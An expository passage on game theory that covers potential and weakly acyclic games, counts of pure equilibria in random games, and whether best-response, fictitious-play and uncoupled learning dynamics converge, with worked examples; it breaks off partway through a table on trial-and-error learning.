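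The two senders who share a fast and a slow line play a congestion game. The fast line gives a sender 10 if they use it alone and 5 if both use it, and the slow line gives 8 and 4. The potential is 10 + 5 = 15 if both choose Fast, 8 + 4 = 12 if both choose Slow, and 10 + 8 = 18 at the two equilibria, where they use different lines. If one sender moves from (Fast, Fast) to the slow line, that sender's payoff rises from 5 to 8 and the potential rises by the same amount, from 15 to 18.

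Congestion games can lose the finite improvement property just because players value the same resource differently. Apt and Simon (2012) discuss such games in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*. The games can have cycles of improving moves, but Milchtaich proved in 1996 that, from every profile, some sequence of improving moves still leads to an equilibrium.

### Acyclic, weakly acyclic and connected games

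Researchers have classified games by how easily play can follow arrows to an equilibrium:

| Class | Condition on the best-response graph |
|---|---|
| Acyclic | It has no cycles. |
| Weakly acyclic | Every profile has a path to some pure equilibrium. |
| Connected | There is a pure equilibrium, and every other profile has a path to every pure equilibrium. |
| Super-connected | There is a pure equilibrium, and every other profile has a path to every profile that has an incoming arrow. |

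Every potential game is acyclic, and every acyclic game is weakly acyclic, because a path that never returns to an earlier profile must end at an equilibrium. Among generic games, every super-connected game is connected, because every equilibrium has incoming arrows, and every connected game is weakly acyclic. The routers' game is super-connected, but it has a cycle and therefore no potential. An acyclic game may not be connected. Suppose two friends each choose one of three cafés and each get 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. If one is at the first café and the other at the second, each can improve only by joining the other, so no path from there leads to a meeting at the third.

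Milchtaich gives short proofs that the first two classes can be recognised by assigning a number to each profile. A game is acyclic exactly when some assignment rises along every arrow. If there are no cycles, minus the length of the longest path from each profile works. A game is weakly acyclic if some assignment gives every non-equilibrium profile at least one arrow to a profile with a higher number, and minus the distance to the nearest equilibrium works. For the routers, this number is minus the number of routers that use a neighbour.

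Whether play can reach an equilibrium may depend on which of the two graphs it follows. Fabrikant and colleagues use this game:

| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The only pure equilibrium is (X, X). Players who start at (H, H) and always choose best responses cycle through the four profiles of H and T forever, as in matching pennies. But at (H, T) the row player can also switch to X, which raises the row player's payoff from 0 to 1. The column player's best response is then X, and play has reached the equilibrium. The game is therefore weakly acyclic when players can make any improving move, but not when they can make only best responses.

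Weak acyclicity is the property to check before using simple learning rules. A game is weakly acyclic if every starting profile has a best-response path to a pure equilibrium. In such a game, even the best-response dynamic with inertia, in which players sometimes repeat their last action instead of best-responding, almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium. In a connected game, someone who decides the order of moves can also steer play from any profile outside equilibrium to whichever pure equilibrium they prefer.

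### How many random games have a pure equilibrium

Suppose all payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A profile is a pure equilibrium if each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. If the players have k₁, …, kₙ actions, a given profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/(k₁ · … · kₙ). There are k₁ · … · kₙ profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the game.

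In a random game, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players grows, or as the number of actions grows for at least two players. A large random game therefore has at least one pure equilibrium with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Small random games are more likely to have one. In a two-by-two game, each player has one best response to each of the other's two actions, which gives 16 equally likely patterns. Only the two patterns that form a cycle have no pure equilibrium, so the probability of having at least one is 7/8.

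These figures change if the two players' payoffs are related. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, compare several types of two-player game in which each player has n actions:

| Type of game | Expected number of pure equilibria | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric (the players could swap roles) | 2 − 1/n | 1.9 |
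| Common interest (equal payoffs) | n²/(2n − 1) | 5.3 |
| Zero-sum | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | 0.0001 |

In an n-by-n game with common interests, a profile is an equilibrium if its payoff is the largest of the 2n − 1 entries in its row and column. In a zero-sum game it must be a saddle point, and only about one in 9,200 random ten-by-ten zero-sum games has one. A large zero-sum game is therefore unlikely to have a pure equilibrium unless it has special structure. Excluding single equilibria, best-response cycles of a given length are about as common in large zero-sum games as in games with independent payoffs.

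### How many of those equilibria simple learning can reach

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, counted how many generic games with a pure equilibrium fall into each class. They represent payoffs only by each player's ranking of the profiles, so there are finitely many games of each size, and they weight these games equally. They prove that there are positive constants c and δ such that, if each of n players has at most δ√(n/log n) actions, at least a fraction 1 − e^(−cn) of these games is connected. Games with many players and few actions are therefore almost always connected if they have a pure equilibrium. In simulations with 10,000 random games of each size, the connected fraction was close to 1 even for fairly small numbers of players and actions.

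The proof uses lines in the graph, which are sets of profiles that differ only in one player's action. All best-response arrows on a line point to that player's best response. Every profile lies on n lines. With 100 players who have two actions each, a typical profile is the best response on about 50 of its lines, so about 50 arrows lead to it and about 50 lead away. Johnston and colleagues show that nearly all profiles have many arrows in both directions, and that with very high probability all of these profiles have paths to each other. Every other profile that isn't an equilibrium has at least one outgoing arrow, and its paths almost certainly lead into this large group. Every equilibrium has arrows from all its neighbours, and some path almost certainly leads to it from the group. Joining these paths gives a path from any non-equilibrium profile to any equilibrium.

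Acyclic games, by contrast, are vanishingly rare, with a share of at most e^(−cn2ⁿ) for some positive constant c. If we fix the actions of all but two players, the remaining two-player game has a best-response cycle with probability at least 1/8. A game with ten players and two actions each contains 1,280 such two-player games that share no arrows, 256 for each of five non-overlapping pairs of players. The probability that none of them has a cycle is at most (7/8)^1280, or less than 10⁻⁷⁴. Potential games are acyclic, so they are at least as rare.

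Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are super-connected tends to 1 as the number of players grows if everyone has two or three actions, and to 0 if everyone has four or more. The obstacle to super-connectedness is a profile whose incoming arrows all come from one line, on which no other profile has an incoming arrow. With n players and k actions each, the expected number of such profiles is n·rⁿ⁻¹, where r = (k − 1)ᵏ/kᵏ⁻¹. The ratio r is 1/2 for two actions, 8/9 for three and 81/64 for four. With three actions, the expected number therefore shrinks slowly as players are added, and is still about 1 with 30 players. These profiles do not stop learners from reaching an equilibrium, so super-connectedness matters less in practice than connectedness.

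The limit is different if the number of players stays fixed and the number of actions grows. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, show that among games with a pure equilibrium, the fraction that are connected then tends to 1 − ζ, where ζ depends on the number of players. The value of ζ is about 0.0132 for three players and 0.00002 for four. For two players, the connected fraction tends to 0.

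Tracing the arrows backwards from an equilibrium explains these numbers. With n players, the equilibrium is the best response on n lines. Each line has k − 1 other profiles, and each of those is the best response on each of its other n − 1 lines with probability 1/k. If k is large, every line therefore leads back to about n − 1 further lines on average, but the number varies, so the search can end after a few steps. For three players, the probability q that the search from one line ends is the smallest solution of q = e^(2(q − 1)), which is about 0.203. The searches from all three of the equilibrium's lines end with probability 0.203³, or about 0.8%, and most profiles then have no path to that equilibrium. Because a game may have several equilibria, the share of games that are not connected is somewhat higher, about 1.3%. With two players, each line leads back to one further line on average,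 and a search of this kind is certain to end.

In two-player games, once one player has best-responded, only the other can gain by moving, so best-response play that enters a cycle cannot leave it. Players who consider every improving move have more ways to leave a cycle. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020) prove in *When "Better" is better than "Best"* that in large random two-player games with a pure equilibrium, players who choose at random among all improving moves reach one with probability close to 1, whereas players who always choose best responses almost always end up in a cycle.

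Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule that uses only a player's own payoffs and the last round's actions can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The counts show that such a rule can still succeed in almost all of these games when there are many players, but they do not measure how long it takes. Johnston and colleagues expect the best-response dynamic with inertia to take time exponential in the number of players.

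They also warn that their uniform weighting may not match the games people actually face. Potential games are vanishingly rare by this count, yet they are a natural model of traffic and shared networks, and a designer who gives a team of agents a common payoff always creates one. Results for two-player games are especially sensitive to the weighting. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, start from independent payoffs and then, separately for each profile, give the second player the first player's payoff with probability p. If both have n actions, the expected number of pure equilibria is p · n²/(2n − 1) + (1 − p). With 100 actions each and p = 0.1, this is about 5.9 instead of 1. For any fixed p above zero, the probability that alternating best responses reach an equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of actions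 grows. At p = 0 it tends to 0, so the discouraging result for two players depends on their payoffs being fully independent.

### The cost of checking a particular game

Given the full payoff table, one can find a game's pure equilibria by marking each player's highest payoff for each combination of the others' actions. The equilibria are the profiles where every player's payoff is marked. To test weak acyclicity, one starts from all the equilibria and follows the best-response arrows backwards until no new profile turns up. The game is weakly acyclic if this search reaches every profile. It is connected if it has at least one equilibrium and a separate search from each one reaches every non-equilibrium profile. The work grows polynomially with the size of the table. For ten players with five actions each, the table has about 98 million payoffs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

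With many players, the full payoff table becomes too large to use. Suppose 100 players have three actions each, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three neighbours. The game has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ action profiles, but it can be described with 100 tables of 81 payoffs, or 8,100 numbers. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a game described this way has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to verify. This remains true even if no player has more than three neighbours and the number of actions is fixed.

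Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₃ or not x₄". Deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true is NP-complete. The game has one player for each variable and one for each clause, and each player can choose true, false or undecided. If some choice of values makes every clause true, the variable players can choose those values and the clause players can choose true. Everyone then gets the highest payoff in the game, so this is an equilibrium. If a clause is false, its player does best to choose undecided, and the variable players in that clause then do best to choose undecided too. The clause player then prefers false, and the variable players go back to true or false. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution.

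Gottlob and colleagues also identify easier cases. If each player's payoff table covers only that player and their neighbours, and the network of neighbours is a tree or close to one, a computer can in polynomial time find a pure equilibrium or establish that there is none. A congestion game always has a pure equilibrium, but finding one is in general as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by step-by-step improvement. There is, however, a polynomial-time method when all players travel between the same two points of a network.

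Checking weak acyclicity is harder still. Fabrikant and colleagues cite a proof by Mirrokni and Skopalik that, for compactly described games, it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For large games, one therefore usually has to rely on conditions that guarantee weak acyclicity. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that a game is weakly acyclic if it has exactly one pure equilibrium and so does every smaller game made by removing actions while leaving each player at least one. The routers' game meets this condition. With two players, it is enough that the game and all these smaller games each have at least one pure equilibrium, but Takahashi and Yamamori found a game with three players and three actions each that meets this weaker condition and is not weakly acyclic.

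Another sufficient condition is that repeatedly deleting actions that are never a best response leaves only the game's equilibria. In the traveller's dilemma with a bonus of 2, a claim of 100 is never a best response, because 99 is the best response even to 100. Once 100 is deleted, 99 is never a best response either, and so on down to 2. Milchtaich also proves that every finite game in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves is weakly acyclic, even when each player chooses a complete plan in advance. Some sequences of best responses can still cycle, because a player may change what their plan prescribes for a position that play never reaches.

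## Learning by best responses when players see each other's actions

In a weakly acyclic game, every profile has a best-response path to a pure equilibrium, but players get there only if their learning rule takes them along such a path. Suppose that each player knows their own payoff function and sees everyone's actions after each round. Such players could use any of these rules:

| Rule | Who may change their action | New action |
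|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time best response | one player, in a fixed order or at random | best response to the others' current actions |
| Better response | one player | any action that pays more than the current one, chosen at random |
| Simultaneous best response | everyone | best response to the others' last actions |
| Best response with inertia | each player independently, with probability p | best response to the others' last actions |
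| Adaptive play | everyone | best response to a random sample of s of the last m rounds |
| Fictitious play | everyone | best response to the frequencies of all past actions |

Under the first four rules, a player whose current action is a best response keeps it, so play that reaches a pure equilibrium stays there. Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Young introduced adaptive play in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993).

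Suppose two hunters in the stag hunt start at (Stag, Hare). If they move one at a time, the first to move switches to the other's choice, and play reaches an equilibrium. If they both best-respond at once, each copies the other's last choice, so play alternates between (Hare, Stag) and (Stag, Hare) forever.

### Why inertia leads to an equilibrium

A little inertia breaks this pattern. Young proved in 2004 that if each player updates with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, play almost surely settles at a pure equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. Players may still move simultaneously because, as Johnston and colleagues point out, they only need some chance of moving one after another.

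Let L be the largest number of moves that any profile needs to reach its nearest pure equilibrium. L is finite because the game has finitely many profiles. From any profile outside equilibrium, take a shortest path of best responses. Its first arrow is a move by one player. If best responses are unique, the next round follows this arrow with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because that player must update and it is enough that the other n − 1 do not. The same holds for each later arrow, so play reaches an equilibrium within L rounds with probability at least

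ε = [p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]ᴸ.

This bound holds from every profile, whatever happened earlier, so the probability that play is still outside equilibrium after kL rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. Play reaches equilibrium within L/ε rounds on average. If players choose at random among tied best responses, ε is smaller but still positive, so the argument still holds.

In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter independently updates with probability p = 1/2. Four things can then happen at (Stag, Hare), each with probability 1/4. If neither hunter updates, nothing changes, and if both do, they swap actions. If only the first updates, play moves to (Hare, Hare), and if only the second does, it moves to (Stag, Stag). Each round therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability 1/2, so the average wait is 2 rounds and the probability of still being mismatched after 10 rounds is 1/1024.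 For other values of p the average wait is 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 5.6 rounds at p = 0.9 and about 51 at p = 0.99. The wait is long when p is near 1 because both hunters usually update and swap actions, as they would under simultaneous best response.

The game between three routers that send traffic directly (D) or through a neighbour (N) has only one equilibrium, DDD. If the routers start at NDD and all best-respond at once, they move to DND, then DDN, then back to NDD, and repeat this cycle forever. With inertia and p = 1/2, let A be the average number of rounds to reach DDD from a profile with one N, and B the average number from a profile with two. Counting the equally likely combinations of updates gives A = 1 + A/2 + B/4 and B = 1 + A/2 + B/2, so A = 6 and B = 8.

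The general bound is much weaker in larger games. With ten players, L = 5 and p = 1/2, the bound on the average wait is 5.6 × 10¹⁵ rounds. Lowering p to 1/10 reduces it to 57 million, because rounds in which exactly one player moves are then more common. Actual waits can be far shorter, since the bound is based on only one path from each profile.

### When no path leads to the equilibrium

Inertia cannot help if the game is not weakly acyclic. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this example:

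| | C | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 9 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T, L). But from (M, C), the column player switches to R, the row player to B, the column player back to C and the row player back to M. No other improving moves are available from these four profiles, so neither best nor better responses ever leave them.

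In the method of Yongacoglu and colleagues, a player who is best-responding keeps the same action, while a dissatisfied player, meaning one who is not best-responding, may try any action, including a worse one. Suppose that dissatisfied players choose uniformly among their three actions. In the cycle, exactly one player is dissatisfied, and that player tries T (if the row player) or L (if the column player) with probability 1/3. Both players are then dissatisfied and choose at random, which leads to (T, L) with probability 1/9. Starting from (M, C), play takes 24 rounds on average to reach (T, L). This kind of experimenting can reach a pure equilibrium in every two-player game that has a strict one, but it fails in some other games with a pure equilibrium.

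### Fixed and random turn order

In a potential game, players who make improving moves one at a time reach an equilibrium in any order. In most other games the order matters a great deal. Heinrich and colleagues drew all payoffs independently at random and compared players who take turns in a fixed rotation with players whose turns come at random. Let q be the product of the players' numbers of actions, leaving out the largest. For more than two players, they proved that the fixed rotation reaches a pure equilibrium with probability at most

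6n√(log q)/√q.

With 30 players and two actions each, q is about 537 million and the bound is 3.5%. About 63% of games of this size have a pure equilibrium. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) proves that, with two actions each, as the number of players grows, best responses in random order reach an equilibrium in almost all games that have one. In simulations by Heinrich and colleagues, random order did so even in fairly small games with three or more players.

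The fixed rotation fails because play is deterministic. Once a player faces the same combination of the others' actions again, they respond the same way, and play repeats from there. This typically happens after each player has faced on the order of √q combinations, so play reaches only a tiny part of the game. With random order, play can leave a cycle at any profile where another player also wants to move.

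Heinrich and colleagues conjectured that best-response play in random order almost always reaches a pure equilibrium in large games that have one and more than two players. Later results by Johnston and colleagues imply a small exception. With three players and very many actions, about 0.8% of pure equilibria can be reached from only a tiny share of profiles. In about 0.5% of the games with a pure equilibrium, all of the pure equilibria are this hard to reach, so play from a random starting profile almost never finds one.

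Random order can also be slower. In simulations with three players, Heinrich and colleagues had players move in a random sequence that then repeated, and varied the sequence's length. With longer sequences, play reached an equilibrium more often, but took more turns on average when it did. They also cite a result by Durand and Gaujal that a fixed rotation is the fastest order on average in potential games.

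### Two-player games with many actions

With two players, random order has no such advantage, because best-response moves alternate between the players anyway. Random order visits the same profiles as strict alternation but takes about twice as many turns. If each player has m actions and payoffs are independent, Heinrich and colleagues' exact formula gives a probability of reaching a pure equilibrium of 87.5% for m = 2, 48% for m = 10 and about 17% for m = 100. For large m, the probability is approximately √(π/m).

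Each best response is equally likely to be any of the player's m actions until a player returns to an action they have used before. Play is at an equilibrium if that action is the one the player is already using, and has entered a cycle if it is an older one. A return to an older action becomes more likely as the number of used actions grows. With 100 actions, play makes about 17 moves before it repeats, and each move has a 1/100 probability of ending at an equilibrium.

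Karelas and colleagues counted the cycles. In a large game with independent payoffs, the number of cycles of 2ℓ profiles is approximately Poisson with mean 1/ℓ, for any fixed ℓ of at least 2. The average is thus 1/2 for cycles of four profiles and 1/3 for cycles of six. The longest cycle has length of order √n, where n is the number of actions per player. Counting each equilibrium as a cycle, the expected total grows like ½ log n, or ¾ log n in symmetric games. With 100 actions and independent payoffs, the exact expected total is about 2.7, including one equilibrium on average. In large zero-sum games, which almost never have a pure equilibrium, best responses nearly always end in a cycle.

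Karelas and colleagues cite numerical work by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, who found that a game's best-response cycles also predict whether several other learning rules converge, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play.

Better responses avoid most of these traps. Four profiles form a best-response cycle if the players' best responses lead from each profile to the next and back to the first. To trap better responses, the four profiles must also contain the mover's two highest payoffs in each of the two rows and two columns, because otherwise a player could leave for a third action. With ten actions each, the expected number of four-profile cycles is 0.405 for best responses, while the expected number of four-profile traps for better responses is only 1/16,200. Amiet and colleagues proved that larger traps are rare too. With K actions each, better responses reach an equilibrium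 with probability 1 − 1/e, the share of large games that have one, up to an error of order 1/K.

### Simultaneous moves when players have the same payoffs

Best responses lead to an equilibrium quickly if the players take turns and have the same payoffs. Karelas and colleagues show that, in a random common-interest game where each player has n actions, the expected number of chains of k successive best responses is about 2n/k!, if k is small compared with √n. With 1,000 actions each, the expected number is about 2.8 for chains of six moves and 0.05 for chains of eight, so play from almost any starting point reaches an equilibrium within a few moves.

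Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, proved that when two players best-respond simultaneously in every round of a random potential game, they almost always end up alternating between two profiles, neither of which is an equilibrium. If the number of actions is large enough, this happens within 11 rounds with probability at least 95%.

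To see why, call the players Ann and Bob. Ann's first action determines Bob's second, which determines Ann's third, and so on. Bob's first action starts another such chain. Each chain is an ordinary sequence of alternating best responses, so it climbs to an equilibrium. But a large game has many equilibria, and the two chains usually reach different ones. From then on, in every round, Ann plays her part of one equilibrium while Bob plays his part of the other, as the hunters do at (Stag, Hare).

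With three or four players, simultaneous best response reached an equilibrium in nearly all of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' simulated potential games, though they have no proof for these cases. The results also held when payoffs were strongly correlated instead of identical. In three-player games with 50 actions and a correlation of at least 0.9, play consistently settled in under 100 rounds. Softmax policy gradient, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs, took about a thousand times as much computing time and reached equilibria with slightly higher payoffs. For two players, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest adding small random perturbations to the best responses, which would break the alternation much as inertia does.

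If actions are continuous, best responses may approach an equilibrium without reaching it. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) studies players who choose how much to contribute to a good that their neighbours also enjoy. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks exponentially, but the rate can be arbitrarily slow if the equilibrium is close to becoming unstable. Suppose two neighbours each want to contribute 1 − δx, where x is the other's contribution. Each time the turn passes from one to the other, the distance to equilibrium is multiplied by δ. The distance halves after about 7 such changes of turn if δ = 0.9, and after about 69 if δ = 0.99.

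### Adaptive play

Adaptive play needs no explicit inertia, because random sampling has the same effect. For example, two hunters might each best-respond to one randomly chosen round of the last three, which were (Stag, Hare), (Hare, Stag) and (Stag, Hare). The second hunter played Stag once, so the first chooses it with probability 1/3. The first played it twice, so the second chooses it with probability 2/3. They make the same choice with probability 4/9, whereas simultaneous best responses to the last round would have mismatched them again.

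Young's convergence theorem covers every weakly acyclic game in which the equilibria at the ends of the paths are strict. Let L again be the length of the longest of the shortest paths to an equilibrium. If the sample size s is at most m/(L + 2), where m is the memory length, adaptive play almost surely settles at a strict equilibrium. The proof resembles the one for inertia. With positive probability, players repeat a profile long enough for one of them to sample only those recent rounds, while the others sample older rounds and keep their actions, so play follows one arrow of the path. The memory must be long enough to hold both kinds of sample. In the stag hunt, L = 1, so the memory must be at least three times the sample size.

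Once the whole memory consists of one strict equilibrium, every sample leads to the same best responses and play stays there. Young calls this state a convention. He also lets players make occasional mistakes, which can move play out of a convention. If mistakes are rare, play typically spends almost all its time at one convention.

### Fictitious play outside zero-sum games

In fictitious play, the question is usually whether the frequencies of past actions approach an equilibrium. Berger (2006) credits Robinson with proving that they do in zero-sum games and Miyazawa with extending the result to all two-by-two games. But frequencies can approach an equilibrium while the players do badly. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés and get 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. They start at different cafés. In each later round, each friend goes to the café the other has visited more often,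 or returns to their own starting café if there is a tie. The friends then swap cafés every round and never meet, even though the frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium, in which they would meet half the time.

If two players ever play a strict pure equilibrium, they repeat it forever. Each player's action was a best response to the opponent's old frequencies, and it is the only best response to the action the opponent has just played. It is therefore the only best response to the new frequencies too.

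Fictitious play may never find such an equilibrium. In Yongacoglu and colleagues' game, two players who start at (M, C) never see T or L, and so never have a reason to choose them. Monderer and Sela use the principle that the process approaches an equilibrium if the players eventually use only a two-by-two part of the game. The frequencies therefore approach an even mixture of M and B against an even mixture of C and R, which gives each player a payoff of 1.5 instead of 9.

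Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the frequencies need not approach any equilibrium when the players have three actions each. As van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, describe his example, one player wants to copy the other, who wants to be one action ahead:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

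In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and expect 1/3. Suppose that they start at (1, 1) and keep their current action when frequencies are tied. Play then goes through six profiles in turn:

| Profile | Rounds on first visit | Rounds on second visit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 29 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 44 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 66 |
| (2, 3) | 7 | 98 |
| (3, 3) | 12 | 145 |
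| (3, 1) | 19 | 214 |

Each stay has to outweigh the frequencies built up before it, so the stays get longer. In the long run each is about 1.47 times as long as the one before (the ratio θ solves θ³ = θ² + 1), so the frequencies keep swinging. After the second stay at (2, 2), which ends in round 184, the column player has chosen action 2 in 63% of all rounds. As a pair, the players do better than in equilibrium, because in every round one of them gets 1, while their equilibrium payoffs add up to only 2/3.

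Berger describes Shapley's cycle as asymptotically stable, so frequencies that start close to it converge to it. But when Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started both players with random mixed strategies in one game of Shapley's class, play converged to equilibrium about a third of the time. The problem extends beyond this example. Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that in games that are not zero-sum, continuous-time fictitious play cannot, in general, converge in a cyclic pattern to a mixed equilibrium where both players use more than two actions.

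Fictitious play can be slow even when it converges. Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* gives a zero-sum game with n actions per player where, under some ways of breaking ties, the error after t rounds shrinks only like t^(−1/n). With ten actions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

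## Working with limited memory and information

Best responses with inertia settle at a pure equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, but some games with a pure equilibrium are not weakly acyclic. If players see everyone's actions and remember every round, they can still find a pure equilibrium in these games by trying all profiles in a prearranged order. This is harder when they remember only a round or two, or see only their own payoffs. Uncoupled players do not know each other's payoffs, so no player alone can recognise an equilibrium.

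### Why remembering one round is not enough

Suppose each player sees everyone's actions but remembers only the last round, and applies the same, possibly random, rule in every round. Hart and Mas-Colell use a three-player game to prove that no such rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. In this game, each player chooses A, B or C, and player 3 counts as the player before player 1.

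| Players who choose C | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 for a player who differs from the player before, 0 for one who matches |
| One | 1 for that player; the other two get 3 each if they differ and 2 each if they match |
| Two | 0 for everyone |
| Three | 6 for everyone |

The only pure equilibrium is (C, C, C). Six other profiles form a best-response cycle, and at each of them only one player can gain by moving:

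| Profile | Payoffs | Player who can gain | Best response leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0, 4, 4 | 1 | BBA |
| BBA | 4, 0, 4 | 2 | BAA |
| BAA | 4, 4, 0 | 3 | BAB |
| BAB | 0, 4, 4 | 1 | AAB |
| AAB | 4, 0, 4 | 2 | ABB |
| ABB | 4, 4, 0 | 3 | ABA |

Players 2 and 3 are best-responding at ABA. Suppose only player 1's payoffs change, so that A is always player 1's best action. ABA is then the only pure equilibrium, because player 2's best response to A is B whatever player 3 does, and player 3's best response to A and B is A. A rule that works in every game must make players 2 and 3 repeat their actions after ABA in this new game, because otherwise play could not settle there. But players 2 and 3 do not know player 1's payoffs, so they must also repeat their actions after ABA in the original game, where only player 1 can then change action.

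If player 1 moves to B, play reaches the next profile of the cycle, where only player 2 can move, by the same argument. If player 1 moves to C instead, play reaches CBA. Players 2 and 3 are best-responding there too, since each gets 3 and would get 2 or 0 from another action. We can again make this profile the only pure equilibrium by changing player 1's payoffs so that C is best when the others play B and A, and A is best otherwise. Players 2 and 3 therefore cannot move from CBA either, so play can only stay there or move to ABA or BBA. By symmetry, the same holds at every profile of the cycle, so at most one player is ever at C and play never reaches (C, C, C).

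The argument shows what any successful one-period rule must do: a player who is best-responding stays, and a player who is not sometimes moves. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the best candidate is the rule under which dissatisfied players choose uniformly among all their actions. If any one-period rule works in all games of a given size, this one does. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, used this fact to determine exactly when one period is enough:

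| Number of players | Games in which best responses are unique | All games |
|---|---|---|
| Two | always enough | enough if one player has only two actions |
| Three | enough if one player has only two actions | not enough |
| Four or more | not enough | not enough |

Ties between payoffs can keep players from reaching a pure equilibrium, even in a game with three players and two actions each. In an example from Jaggard and colleagues, the third player's first action always pays that player 1 and leaves the other two playing matching pennies. The second action pays the third player 1 at the game's only pure equilibrium and 0 elsewhere. A third player who starts with the first action is always best-responding and never moves, so the other two cycle forever.

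### What a second round of memory adds

With two rounds of memory, players can tell whether they have just reached an action profile or have repeated it. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, a player repeats its action if the last two profiles were the same and that action was a best response. Otherwise, the player chooses uniformly at random among all its actions.

Once a pure equilibrium occurs twice in a row, it lasts forever, because everyone is best-responding. To see that this eventually happens, let N be the number of profiles. If the last two profiles differ, everyone randomises, so the next profile is a given equilibrium with probability 1/N. Everyone then randomises again, unless the equilibrium has already occurred twice in a row, and it repeats with probability 1/N. If the last two profiles were the same but not an equilibrium, at least one player is not best-responding and randomises,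 so the profile changes with probability at least 1/2. From any state, play therefore settles within three rounds with probability at least 1/(2N²), which means it almost surely settles eventually.

The three-player game has N = 27 action profiles. If players always chose at random, they would need 27² + 27 = 756 rounds on average to play (C, C, C) twice in a row. When a profile repeats, some players keep their actions instead of choosing at random, which raises the average to about 775 rounds. The wait grows roughly with the square of the number of profiles. For ten players with five actions each and a single pure equilibrium, it is about 95 trillion rounds.

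Hart and Mas-Colell credit Aniol Llorente with a proof that one player can remember only the last round if all the others remember the last two, and that this requirement cannot be weakened further.

Jaggard and colleagues found a much faster rule that uses no randomness and three rounds of memory. The players agree in advance on an order that cycles through all profiles. When the last two profiles are the same, each player best-responds to that profile, keeping their current action if it is already a best response. If anyone changes action, everyone can see that the repeated profile was not an equilibrium, so they all go to the next profile in the order and repeat it. Rejecting a profile takes at most three rounds, so the players find (C, C, C) in at most 80 rounds and the equilibrium of the ten-player game in about 29 million. The rule works from any starting point, but every player must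 use the same order. Jaggard and colleagues also have a rule without randomness that uses two rounds of memory, for games in which everyone has at least four actions. With one round of memory, any rule without randomness fails in some games of every size.

### Players who see only their own payoffs

The two-period rule requires players to see everyone's actions and to know which of their own actions would have been a best response. Completely uncoupled players lack both kinds of information, so they can learn about their other actions only by trying them. They may settle on a profile that is not an equilibrium if they stop experimenting, but continued experiments keep moving them away from equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell expected that any positive result for such players would require them to experiment even at equilibrium.

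Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no completely uncoupled dynamic makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. This result is stronger than the one-period theorem because it holds even when players can remember their whole history and change their rule over time. But Babichenko also constructed a completely uncoupled dynamic under which play almost surely converges to an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small chosen amount by deviating.

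In an earlier version, a 2010 discussion paper, Babichenko shows that if players have finite memory, no completely uncoupled dynamic can make the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria converge to 100% in almost all games that have a pure equilibrium. Such a dynamic can still reach any share below 100%, such as 99%.

### Trial-and-error learning

Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, gives a rule of this kind. Each player remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods:

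| Mood | What the player does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Plays the benchmark action, but tries another at random with a small probability ε | Adopts the new action and its payoff as benchmarks if it pays more than the old benchmark. If the payoff changes without an experiment, becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall. |
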